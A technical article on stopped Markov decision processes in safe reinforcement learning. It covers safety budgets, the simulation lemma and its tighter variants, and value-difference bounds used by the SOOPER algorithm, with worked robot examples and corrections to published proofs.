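# Stopped Markov decision processes and optimistic model-based safe exploration

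## How a decision process is stopped, and what a safety budget requires

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices, each of which yields an immediate reward and affects the situation in which the agent makes the next choice. A stopped MDP runs until its history meets a set condition, then gives a final reward and no reward after that. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting and observing the results, uses stopped MDPs for safe exploration, which means learning in the real environment while keeping harm under a fixed limit throughout. The agent has a trusted, cautious policy and is still learning a better one. It plans by simulating episodes in a learned model of the environment, and each simulated episode ends where the cautious policy would take over in reality.

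Stopped MDPs have other names in the literature. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call theirs a "planning MDP" in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, and others use the term "early terminated MDP".

### States, rewards and a limit on cost

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and its value is the reward that it earns on average when a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size:

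$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big)$$

A warehouse robot carries a box from a dock to a shelf. It earns a reward of 10 on the move that delivers the box and nothing on other moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A dry route takes five moves, so the reward is discounted four times and is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. A short cut over a wet patch takes two moves, so the reward is discounted once and is worth 9. The robot should always take the short cut if only reward matters.

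Now suppose that the owner charges a cost of 1 for the move onto the wet patch. A constrained MDP adds such a second signal $c(s,a)$ and asks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected discounted cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are also averaged over the starting state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, call $d$ the safety budget, as do Wendl and colleagues. If one step costs at most $c_{\max}$, the discounted total cannot exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026, *Beyond Hard Constraints*), so any larger budget constrains nothing. For the robot, this bound is 10.

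A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over runs. With a budget of $d = 0.5$, the robot may toss a fair coin at the dock and take the short cut on heads. Its expected cost is then 0.5 and its value 7.78, the best that these two routes allow. But each trip by the short cut costs 1, twice the budget. Sootla and colleagues consider this kind of limit too weak for some uses, such as landing an aircraft, and require every run to stay within the budget with probability one. Under their version, the robot cannot take the short cut and its value is 6.56. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, constrains expected cost, so its guarantee applies to the average and not to each run.

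### Building the stopped process

To stop an MDP one needs a stopping rule, which decides at each step whether the process ends, and a terminal reward $G(s)$. The construction adds a single new state, $s_\dagger$, from which no action leads anywhere else. Wherever the rule fires, the transition goes to $s_\dagger$ instead of its ordinary destination:

$$\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } s' = s_\dagger & \text{if the rule fires at } (s,a) \text{ or } s = s_\dagger \\ p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

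$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} G(s) & \text{if the rule fires at } (s,a) \\ 0 & \text{if } s = s_\dagger \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this form, which follows Wendl and colleagues, the terminal reward replaces the ordinary reward of the step on which the rule fires. If that happens at step $\tau$, the whole episode is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^{\tau} G(s_\tau)$$

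and if the rule never fires, the episode is worth what it was worth before.

Suppose the rule triggers whenever the robot tries to enter the wet patch, and the terminal reward is 6.56, the return of the dry route from the dock. Heading for the water now earns 6.56 instead of 9, so the short cut is no longer better than the dry route. If there is also a three-move dry route worth 8.1, a planner that maximizes return will take it and never trigger the rule. With a terminal reward of 9.5, the same planner would choose to trigger the rule.

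A stopped MDP is simpler to solve than a constrained one. The stopping rule replaces the constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can solve it. The usual treatment of a constrained MDP penalizes cost with a multiplier and searches for the policy and the multiplier together, a min-max problem that Brahmanage and Kumar describe as prone to instability.

### Why the cost so far belongs in the state

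The wet-patch rule depends only on the current state and action. A rule that enforces a budget also depends on how much of it the agent has already used, so the process may end on one visit to a position but continue on another. Since the position alone no longer determines what happens next, the process is no longer Markov.

*SCPO* (2023) gives an example with episodes of ten steps and a total cost limit of 5. The agent reaches the limit at the fifth step and must then leave the costly state, but a policy that sees only the current state has to guess when to leave. If the state also includes the cumulative cost, a deterministic policy can leave at the right step.

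Discounting adds a complication, since a cost at step $t$ uses up only $\gamma^t$ times its size. An agent that stores the unspent part of the budget would also have to store the time. Sootla and colleagues avoid the clock by rescaling the remaining budget at every step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The number $z_t$ is the remaining budget in the units of the current step. A rule may stop the process when the discounted cost so far, $c_{<t}$, plus a discounted forecast $q$ of the cost still to come reaches the budget $d$, so that $c_{<t} + \gamma^t q \ge d$. Subtracting $c_{<t}$ and dividing by $\gamma^t$ gives $q \ge z_t$, so the state needs only one extra number, $z_t$, to apply the rule. SOOPER uses a rule of this kind to end its planned episodes at the point where the safe policy takes over.

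*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for budgets that must hold at every moment. The agent needs to know only the cumulative cost, not the full cost history, so it can plan in a larger, unconstrained MDP that pairs each state with a cumulative cost. Including every possible cost would give infinitely many states, so the paper keeps only the pairs that the agent could reach without breaking the constraint.

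Brahmanage and Kumar note, however, that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces the constraint in deterministic processes but fails in stochastic ones, where the *expected* cost can exceed $d$. Let $d$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ 0.9, and suppose the robot's first move costs nothing and is equally likely to end in a wet bay or a dry one. Leaving the wet bay always costs 1, while a cautious robot can leave the dry bay at no cost. The forecast for the first move is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the rule allows it. A robot that reaches the dry bay has incurred no cost, so the rule also allows it to take a short cut that costs 0.55, because 0.9 × 0.55 is 0.495. The average cost over both bays is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.495, or about 0.70. This exceeds the budget because the rule allows a cost of up to 0.5 in the dry bay without counting the 0.45 that the wet bay already adds to the average. Brahmanage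 and Kumar respond by tracking a quantity other than the exact remaining budget. The same arithmetic is relevant to SOOPER, whose rule adds realised cost to a forecast in a process with random noise.

### What brings a process to a stop

In some problems the decision maker chooses when to stop. *Optimal Observation-Intervention Trade-Off in Optimisation Problems with Causal Structure* (2023) sets up such a problem as an MDP with two actions: "stop" yields a reward and ends the process, while "continue" yields a different reward and lets the process go on. The choice may depend only on what has happened so far. Choosing when to stop is a special case of choosing actions. *Optimal stopping time on discounted semi-Markov processes* (2021) proves that every stopping time corresponds to a deterministic policy that may depend on the history, and vice versa, with the same expected discounted cost.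 The term "stopped Markov decision process" appears in Horiguchi's *Markov decision processes with a stopping time constraint* (2001), where the decision maker picks both a policy and a stopping time.

In other problems, an event in the world ends the process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) study a robot that has to reach a goal without first running into an obstacle, and the process ends when it reaches either one. The agent's actions affect when the process ends, but the agent does not choose the moment. Mazumdar et al. prefer this to a fixed number of steps because a policy can satisfy a safety constraint over a fixed period and still visit an unsafe state later.

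A safety rule like SOOPER's ends only the planned episode. On the warehouse floor, the robot keeps driving under its cautious policy and collecting reward and cost. The terminal reward therefore has to represent what happens next, whereas after a crash or a delivery there may be nothing further to represent.

### Time limits and the ignored tail

Experiments also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, because they can't run forever. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning environments, separates termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which depends on a time limit. After termination the remaining value is zero, but after truncation the agent could have kept collecting reward, so a learning algorithm should use an estimate of the last state's value. The paper's example is a car race over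 a set number of laps. If the finish terminates the process, a car that would crash just beyond the line loses no reward. If the finish only truncates it, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and more sustainable.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy as the return up to the cut at step $T$ plus what lies beyond it:

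$$V_r^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^{T} V_r^{\pi}(s_T)\Big)$$

An algorithm that treats truncation as termination drops the last term. In a simulated task where a robot must hop forward, an agent trained to maximize only the time-limited return learned to throw itself forward as time ran out. An agent that kept the last term trained on 200-step episodes and could then hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues include the remaining time in the state, for the same reason that a budget rule needs the accumulated cost in the state.

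The dropped term has a simple bound. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ and none is negative, the best possible future from step $T$ onwards earns $R_{\max}$ at every step, and the geometric series gives

$$0 \le \gamma^{T} V_r^{\pi}(s_T) \le \frac{\gamma^{T} R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most $R_{\max} = 1$, an endless episode is worth at most 100. Stopping after 200 steps can leave out as much as 13.4 of that, and it takes 459 steps to bring the omitted part below 1. The same bound holds for cost, with $c_{\max}$ in place of $R_{\max}$, but how much the omitted cost matters depends on the safety budget. An omitted cost of 1 is small compared with a budget of 25 but is twice a budget of 0.5.

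Wendl and colleagues handle the tail in their regret proof by making episodes longer over time. Episode $n$ has length $T_n = -\log n / \log\sqrt{\gamma}$, chosen so that the weight on everything beyond the cut is $1/n$. These weights sum to at most $\log N + 1$ over $N$ episodes. At a discount of 0.99, the formula gives about 459 steps for episode 10 and 917 for episode 100. A fixed limit of 1,000 steps would be long enough until roughly episode 152.

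### Planning with a model that may be wrong

In safe exploration the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from its own experience. Wendl and colleagues assume that the next state equals an unknown function $f(s,a)$ plus random noise. After $n$ episodes the learned model supplies a best guess $\mu_n(s,a)$ and a measure of its own uncertainty, $\sigma_n(s,a)$, which is small where the agent has seen much data and large where it has seen little. The noise is something else: it stays however much the agent learns. The plausible models are all functions $\tilde f$ that stay close enough to the best guess,

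$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the band. The agent keeps only models that have passed this test in every episode so far, so a model once excluded never returns. The theory then assumes calibration: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small chosen $\delta$, the true function is among the plausible models throughout. If that fails, the guarantees built on it fail too.

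Suppose the model predicts that the robot will slide 1 metre on a certain floor, with $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta_n = 2$. Any slide between 0.8 and 1.2 metres is then plausible. If the loading dock ends 1.1 metres away, the pessimistic estimate is based on a slide of 1.2 metres, which means a fall. If the box has to stop 0.9 metres away, the optimistic estimate is based on a slide of 0.9 metres, which means a delivery. In general, the optimistic estimate of a policy's reward and the pessimistic estimate of its cost are each the highest value under any plausible model.

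Safe exploration applies optimism to reward and pessimism to cost because errors in the two estimates have different consequences. If an agent overestimates the reward of an untried route, it gets one mediocre episode and data that correct its model. Underestimating a route's cost also leads to a correction, but only after the agent has incurred the cost that the budget was meant to prevent. Mazumdar and colleagues accordingly observe that optimism improves exploration but does not guarantee that the safety constraint holds.

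Pessimism can keep the agent from trying the best safe policy, because the plausible models differ so widely at the start that this policy may look dangerous in one of them. The agent therefore has to enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, a process known as expansion. This requires collecting data where uncertainty prevents it from certifying more policies, sometimes in places that promise little reward. Wendl and colleagues stress that an agent that seeks reward only within its current safe set may therefore never find the best safe policy.

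Safety alone would be easy, since the robot can take the dry route for ever. Regret measures what such caution gives up. Cumulative regret adds the shortfall against the best safe policy $\pi_c^*$ over all $N$ learning episodes, while simple regret counts only the shortfall of the final policy:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big), \qquad \text{simple regret} = J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\pi_N)$$

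With the budget of 0.5, the best safe policy was the coin toss, worth 7.78, so a robot that always stays dry loses 1.22 every episode. A robot that spends its first 200 episodes exploring, delivers nothing, and then plays the best safe policy ends up with zero simple regret. But it loses 1,556 while exploring, and the cautious robot stays ahead on total reward until about episode 1,276. A guarantee on simple regret would be the same if the exploring robot had delivered nothing for 20,000 episodes. Cumulative regret includes the loss from every episode, so a guarantee that it grows more slowly than $N$ forces the average shortfall per episode towards zero.

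## How far the value in a learned model can be from the true value

An agent that plans in a learned model chooses its policy by the value it computes there, but it earns its reward in the true process. A value difference bound limits the gap between the policy's values in the model and in the true process. The best-known one is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in their work on efficient exploration. It compares one policy's value in two MDPs, usually the true process and an estimate of it, and bounds the error in that value in terms of the errors in the estimated transitions and rewards.

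### Replacing one transition at a time

Let $p$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat p$ the estimated ones, and suppose for now that the agent knows the reward. A fixed policy has the value $V$ in the true process and $\hat V$ in the model. Now imagine a mixed episode whose first $k$ transitions follow the model and whose later transitions follow the true process. Its value is

$$W_k = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^k V(s_k)\Big)$$

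With $k = 0$ the whole episode is real, so $W_0 = V(s_0)$. As $k$ grows, discounting shrinks the real part towards nothing and $W_k$ approaches $\hat V(s_0)$. Going from $W_k$ to $W_{k+1}$ changes only the transition out of $s_k$. The rewards up to that point stay the same, and whatever state comes next still has its true value, so

$$W_{k+1} - W_k = \gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big(e(s_k,a_k)\big), \qquad e(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(s')$$

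The quantity $e(s,a)$ is the one-step error in expected next value. Adding up all the changes gives an exact identity:

$$\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1} e(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

A wrong transition therefore matters only if it changes the expected next value. For example, predicting one state in place of another with the same value adds no error to the value.

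To turn the identity into a bound, suppose that under the policy the estimated and true probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, summed over all next states. Half of this difference is probability that the model puts in the wrong places, and the other half is the same probability missing from the right ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing $\epsilon_T/2$ of probability changes the expected next value by at most $\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. The discounts $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Allowing also for an error of up to $\epsilon_R$ in the expected reward of each step gives the simulation lemma in the form used by Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*:

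$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Kearns and Singh limited the error in each transition probability separately. Later work replaced this with a limit on the sum.

Stanford's *CS234* (2022), a course on reinforcement learning, uses the lemma to explain the threshold $M$ in the algorithm R-MAX. R-MAX assigns each action in a given state the highest possible reward until it has tried that action $M$ times there, and then switches to the averages it has observed. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. After one trial, the model gives the observed state a probability of 1, so $\epsilon_T$ is 1. After 100 trials, the observed frequency is typically within 0.05 of one half, so $\epsilon_T$ is about 0.1. By the lemma, this smaller transition error gives a tighter bound on the error in the values R-MAX uses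 to plan.

A further problem is that a planner may pick a policy precisely because the model overestimates it, but the resulting loss is limited. The chosen policy has at least as high a value in the model as the truly best policy, so its true value can fall short of the best by at most the model's overestimate of the chosen policy plus its underestimate of the best one. Lobel and Parr conclude that the loss is at most twice the bound for a single policy. If the agent can represent only some policies, the bound in the Stanford course also includes the gap between the best of those and the best policy overall.

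### How loose the classical bound is

The classical bound is weak when the discount factor is near 1 because it divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_T = 0.02$ and no reward error, it allows a gap of 99, although no value can exceed 100. With $\epsilon_T = 0.05$, it allows a gap of 247.5, which is larger than any possible gap.

In their paper for the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Lobel and Parr trace this weakness to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It lets the model misplace another $\epsilon_T/2$ of probability at every step, so after enough steps the model has misplaced more probability than there is. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two processes' distributions over states have in common. At least a share $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of it is left after $t$ steps.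 Summing over steps, they obtain

$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the two cases above, this gives 49.7 and 71.2. The new bound is also tighter for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. Over 100 steps with $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the classical bound is 49.5 and the new one is 36.6. For very small errors the two bounds are almost equal, because the classical bound is the linear approximation to the new one around zero error.

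Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the tightest possible given only $\epsilon_T$, $\epsilon_R$ and $\gamma$. Their example has two states. In the true process, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the model, that state gives a reward of $1-\epsilon_R$, and each step has probability $\epsilon_T/2$ of leading to the other state, which gives no reward forever. The gap in value then equals the bound. The only transition error in the model is a chance of ending a process that really continues. Lobel and Parr note that this has the same effect as lowering the model's discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)$.

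### When both processes stop by the same rule

In a stopped MDP, both the true process and the model can end. Let them share the stopping rule and the terminal reward $G$, and call their values $U$ and $\hat U$. Once the rule fires, at step $\tau$, both pay the same $G(s_\tau)$ and nothing more, so replacing the true transition with the estimated one makes no difference from that step on. The identity keeps only the earlier terms:

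$$\hat U(s_0) - U(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t+1} e(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

with $U$ in place of $V$ in the definition of $e$. The gap is the expected discounted sum, over steps before stopping only, of the one-step error in expected next value. If planned episodes always end at the edge of the wet patch, the model can be completely wrong about how the robot slides on it without affecting the gap.

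When the rule enforces a safety budget, the state includes the remaining budget $z_t$. This adds no model error if the agent knows the cost function, because the next $z$ depends on the cost of the current step and not on where the robot moves next. The rule may also use a learned forecast of cost, as SOOPER's does. The identity still holds if the forecast is wrong, as long as both processes use the same forecast.

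Consider a process that pays 2 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. After each step, it has a probability of 0.10 of moving to a state where the rule fires, which pays 5 on the next step and nothing afterwards. The model puts this probability at 0.05. The two values satisfy

$$U = 2 + 0.9\,(0.90\,U + 0.10\times 5), \qquad \hat U = 2 + 0.9\,(0.95\,\hat U + 0.05\times 5)$$

so $U = 2.45/0.19 = 12.89$ and $\hat U = 2.225/0.145 = 15.34$. The model overestimates the value by 2.45.

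The identity gives the same number. The model moves 0.05 of probability from stopping, worth 5, to continuing, worth 12.89, so the one-step error is 0.05 × 7.89, or about 0.39. An episode in the model is still running at step $t$ with probability $0.95^t$, so the discounted number of unstopped steps is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95)$, or about 6.90. Multiplying the one-step error by 0.9 and by 6.90 gives 2.45.

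A bound has to replace the difference of 7.89 with something the agent knows in advance, such as the largest possible value, which is 20 for a reward of 2 per step. Each result in the table is the product of 0.9, 0.05 and the two numbers before it.

| Calculation | Discounted steps | Value at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound that ignores stopping | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Bound that counts only unstopped steps | 6.90 | 20 | 6.21 |
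| Exact gap | 6.90 | 7.89 | 2.45 |

Lobel and Parr's formula also gives 6.21 here, once its rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 2 and the payment of 5 is treated as 0.5 per step forever. The two results agree only because the model's stopping probability happens to equal the amount of probability it assigns to the wrong outcomes. If the true and estimated stopping probabilities were 0.20 and 0.15, Lobel and Parr's formula would still give 6.21, but counting only unstopped steps would give 3.83. Knowing that episodes tend to be short can therefore give a smaller bound than knowing only the size of the transition error.

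The derivation also works in reverse, starting in the model and replacing its transitions with true ones. The steps then come from the true process and the next values from the model. In the example, the true process has 5.26 discounted unstopped steps and the value at stake is 15.34 − 5, and the result is again 2.45. Both versions are useful because the agent can simulate steps in the model before it acts, but it collects its data from steps in the true process.

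### When the terminal reward is an estimate

Model error after stopping comes back if the terminal reward is itself an estimate. Suppose the model pays $\hat G$ where the correct amount is $G$. The gap then has an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big(\gamma^{\tau}\big(\hat G(s_\tau) - G(s_\tau)\big)\Big)$$

In the example, the model's discounted probability of stopping is 0.9 × 0.05 × 6.90, or 0.31. Overestimating the payment of 5 by one unit therefore increases the gap by 0.31.

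In safe exploration, the agent may use its learned model to calculate $G$, the safe policy's return after it takes over. The estimate then includes the model's errors about every later step. The ordinary simulation lemma applies to those steps, with the safe policy's actions in place of the planned ones. Wendl and colleagues prove such a bound for SOOPER, whose terminal reward is the lowest value of the safe policy under any plausible model. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, this terminal reward cannot exceed the safe policy's true value.

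### How noise turns a prediction error into a value error

The sum $\epsilon_T$ suits a process with few states. A robot's state is a set of continuous quantities such as position and speed, and its model predicts an average next state. The natural measure of error is then the distance between the predicted average $\mu_n(s,a)$ and the true one, $f(s,a)$. Even a small error can greatly change the outcome. If the robot comes to rest near the edge of a dock, a model that is off by a centimetre may predict a delivery when the robot would fall. Random noise reduces this sensitivity, because the robot's final position varies anyway and a slight shift in the average changes the probability of a fall only slightly.

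Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, put a number on this effect. Take two Gaussian distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For any function $g$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_1(g) - \mathbb{E}_2(g) \le \min\Big\{\frac{\|m_1 - m_2\|}{\sigma},\, 1\Big\}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_1(g^2)}$$

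The left side equals the average, under the first distribution, of $g$ times one minus the ratio of the second density to the first. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the product of the square root on the right, which measures the typical size of $g$, and a measure of how far the densities differ. For Gaussians the square of the second factor is $\exp(\|m_1-m_2\|^2/\sigma^2) - 1$, which is approximately $\|m_1-m_2\|^2/\sigma^2$ when the means are close. The limit of 1 holds because $\mathbb{E}_2(g)$ cannot be negative, so the difference cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}_1(g)$.

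Kakade and colleagues write $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ in the exponential formula, although their derivation gives $\sigma^2$. With the correct exponent, their remaining steps give a constant of about 1.2 in front of the distance. Their stated inequality is still true, but proving it requires a more careful argument that uses $g \ge 0$.

The warehouse robot's model predicted a slide of 1 metre, with an error of up to 0.2 metres. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the ratio of error to noise is 0.4, so the error in expected next value is at most 40% of the typical next value. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres or less, the ratio reaches 1 and the lemma gives no useful limit.

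The function $g$ does not have to be smooth. This matters because the value of a stopped process can jump from one position to the next, when the process stops at one and not at the other. A bound that relied on the value changing gradually would fail at the jump.

### Weighting steps by the model's uncertainty

The agent doesn't know the distance between $f$ and $\mu_n$, but it does know its own uncertainty $\sigma_n$ (not to be confused with the noise $\sigma$). Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, combine the Gaussian lemma with the one-step identity to bound the gap in terms of $\sigma_n$. Write $J_r(\pi,f)$ for a policy's value under the true dynamics and $J_r(\pi,\mu_n)$ for its value when the next state is the model's best guess plus noise. For processes that never stop, they prove that

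$$|J_r(\pi,\mu_n) - J_r(\pi,f)| \le \lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big), \qquad \lambda_n = C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta_n}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ is the number of quantities that make up the state. The inequality holds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, because it depends on calibration. The expectation may follow either the model or the true process, for the reason given above. Wendl and colleagues use the same factor for SOOPER and cite an earlier workshop paper by Sukhija's group for it.

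Each part of $\lambda_n$ comes from a step of the argument:

- $C/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that a wrong next state can gain or lose. $C$ is at least the highest reward per step, $R_{\max}$. It must also cover the kernel's limit on the model's uncertainty, because Sukhija and colleagues later treat uncertainty as a kind of reward and apply the same bound to it.
- The single $\gamma$ is there because an error in one transition affects value only from the next step on.
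- $(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta_n$ converts uncertainty into distance. The plausible models stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the best guess in every coordinate, so $\beta_n$ alone would be enough. Both papers take the larger factor from earlier work, which makes the bound three times looser than necessary for a state with four coordinates.
- $1/\sigma$ comes from the Gaussian lemma.

The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 at a discount of 0.9 and 99 at a discount of 0.99. The discounted sum of uncertainty can also grow tenfold between these two discounts, so the whole bound can grow about a hundredfold. The classical lemma has the same dependence on $(1-\gamma)^2$. For episodes of $T$ steps without discounting, Sukhija and colleagues replace $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with $T$.

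Halving the noise $\sigma$ doubles $\lambda_n$, and with no noise there is no bound. But less noise also makes each observation more informative. The theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby observations and gives an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for each prediction. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1 for some state and action, and the agent observes that pair 100 times. Under the formula that Sukhija and colleagues give, the uncertainty falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{100+\sigma^2}$, so the ratio $\sigma_n/\sigma$ is just under 0.1 for any small $\sigma$. For a pair far from all the data, the uncertainty is still 1 and the ratio is $1/\sigma$. Low noise therefore makes the bound large mainly where the agent has little data.

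The factor $\lambda_n$ can still be very large. With $C = 1$, a discount of 0.99, four state coordinates, $\beta_n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 5,940. No value exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if the discounted sum of uncertainty is below about 0.017, which requires an average uncertainty of less than 0.2% of the noise. The bound is this loose partly because the final formula drops the limit of 1 from the Gaussian lemma, so a single very uncertain step can add more to the bound than the highest possible value. The bound is useful mainly for proving that the gap vanishes as the model improves. In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues choose the weight on uncertainty empirically instead of using the theoretical $\lambda_n$.

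The bound saves computation. To find the highest value that a policy could have under any plausible model, an agent would have to search over dynamics as well as policies, which Kakade and colleagues describe as NP-hard in general. Sukhija and colleagues note that the most efficient method they know of for this search adds an artificial control for each state coordinate. With the bound, the agent simulates only its best guess of the dynamics and adds $\lambda_n\|\sigma_n\|$ to the reward at each step. If the model is calibrated, the resulting total is at least the policy's true value. SOOPER adds a similar term to the cost of its safe policy to decide where a planned episode should stop, and its regret proof uses the version for rewards.

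### The stopped version in SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues extend the bound to the stopped process in which SOOPER plans. The new bound has the same form as the one above, but its factor is twice as large and its sum continues after the safe policy has taken over. The factor doubles because of how they bound the terminal reward. The plausible model that gives the safe policy its lowest value may lie on the opposite side of the best guess from the true dynamics, so it can be up to twice as far from them as the best guess is.

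Their lemma compares the return of the planned policy under $\mu_n$ with its return under $f$, and both returns include the same terminal reward. The stopped identity shows that this comparison needs neither the doubling nor the steps after stopping. Writing $\tilde J$ for the return of the stopped process, the argument gives

$$|\tilde J(\pi,\mu_n) - \tilde J(\pi,f)| \le \lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)$$

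with the original $\lambda_n$. The published bound is therefore correct but looser than it has to be. Uncertainty after stopping does matter when one compares the planned return with what the robot really earns, because the robot then collects the safe policy's true reward and not the estimate.

The lemma also contains a misprint that reverses the stopping condition. As printed, the process continues when the cost so far plus the forecast reaches the budget, and stops otherwise. The paper's definition of the planning process gives the condition correctly, and the lemma makes sense only with that version.

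### Comparing two policies in the same process

The simulation lemma compares two processes under one policy. Safe exploration also requires a comparison of two policies in one process, for example a learned policy $\pi$ and a safe policy $\pi'$. The advantage of an action is the change in expected return from taking it once and then following $\pi'$, compared with following $\pi'$ at once:

$$A^{\pi'}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}V^{\pi'}(s') - V^{\pi'}(s)$$

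The performance difference lemma adds up these advantages along the path of the other policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi'}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The derivation takes one line. In the sum

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi'}(s_t)\big)\Big)$$

each $\gamma^{t+1}V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next step's negative term, which leaves the rewards of $\pi$ minus $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$. The same identity holds for cost. Sukhija and colleagues credit the lemma to Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002) and derive their value difference bound from it by keeping the policy fixed and changing the dynamics.

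Suppose the process in the earlier example, with its true stopping probability of 0.10, follows a cautious policy, whose value is 12.89. A bolder policy earns 3 per step but has a stopping probability of 0.20. Taking the bold action once and then returning to the cautious policy is worth 3 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 12.89 + 0.2 × 5), or 13.18, so the bold action's advantage is 0.29. The bold policy has 3.57 discounted unstopped steps, which gives a total gain of 1.03. Solving directly for the bold policy's value gives 13.93, which is also 1.03 more than the cautious policy's value.

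The states in the sum must come from $\pi$, while the advantage is relative to $\pi'$. Using the cautious policy's 5.26 unstopped steps in the example would wrongly give a gain of 1.52. SOOPER's regret proof contains this kind of mistake. It compares the best safe policy with a version of it that the agent's trusted safe policy sometimes interrupts, and takes both the states and the advantage from the interrupted version. Measuring the advantage relative to the best safe policy, keeping the states from the interrupted version and reversing the sign repairs the proof. The bound on regret stays the same, because the rest of the proof uses only how far the two policies' actions differ and the highest possible value.

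## Finite models that stop at a goal or a forbidden state

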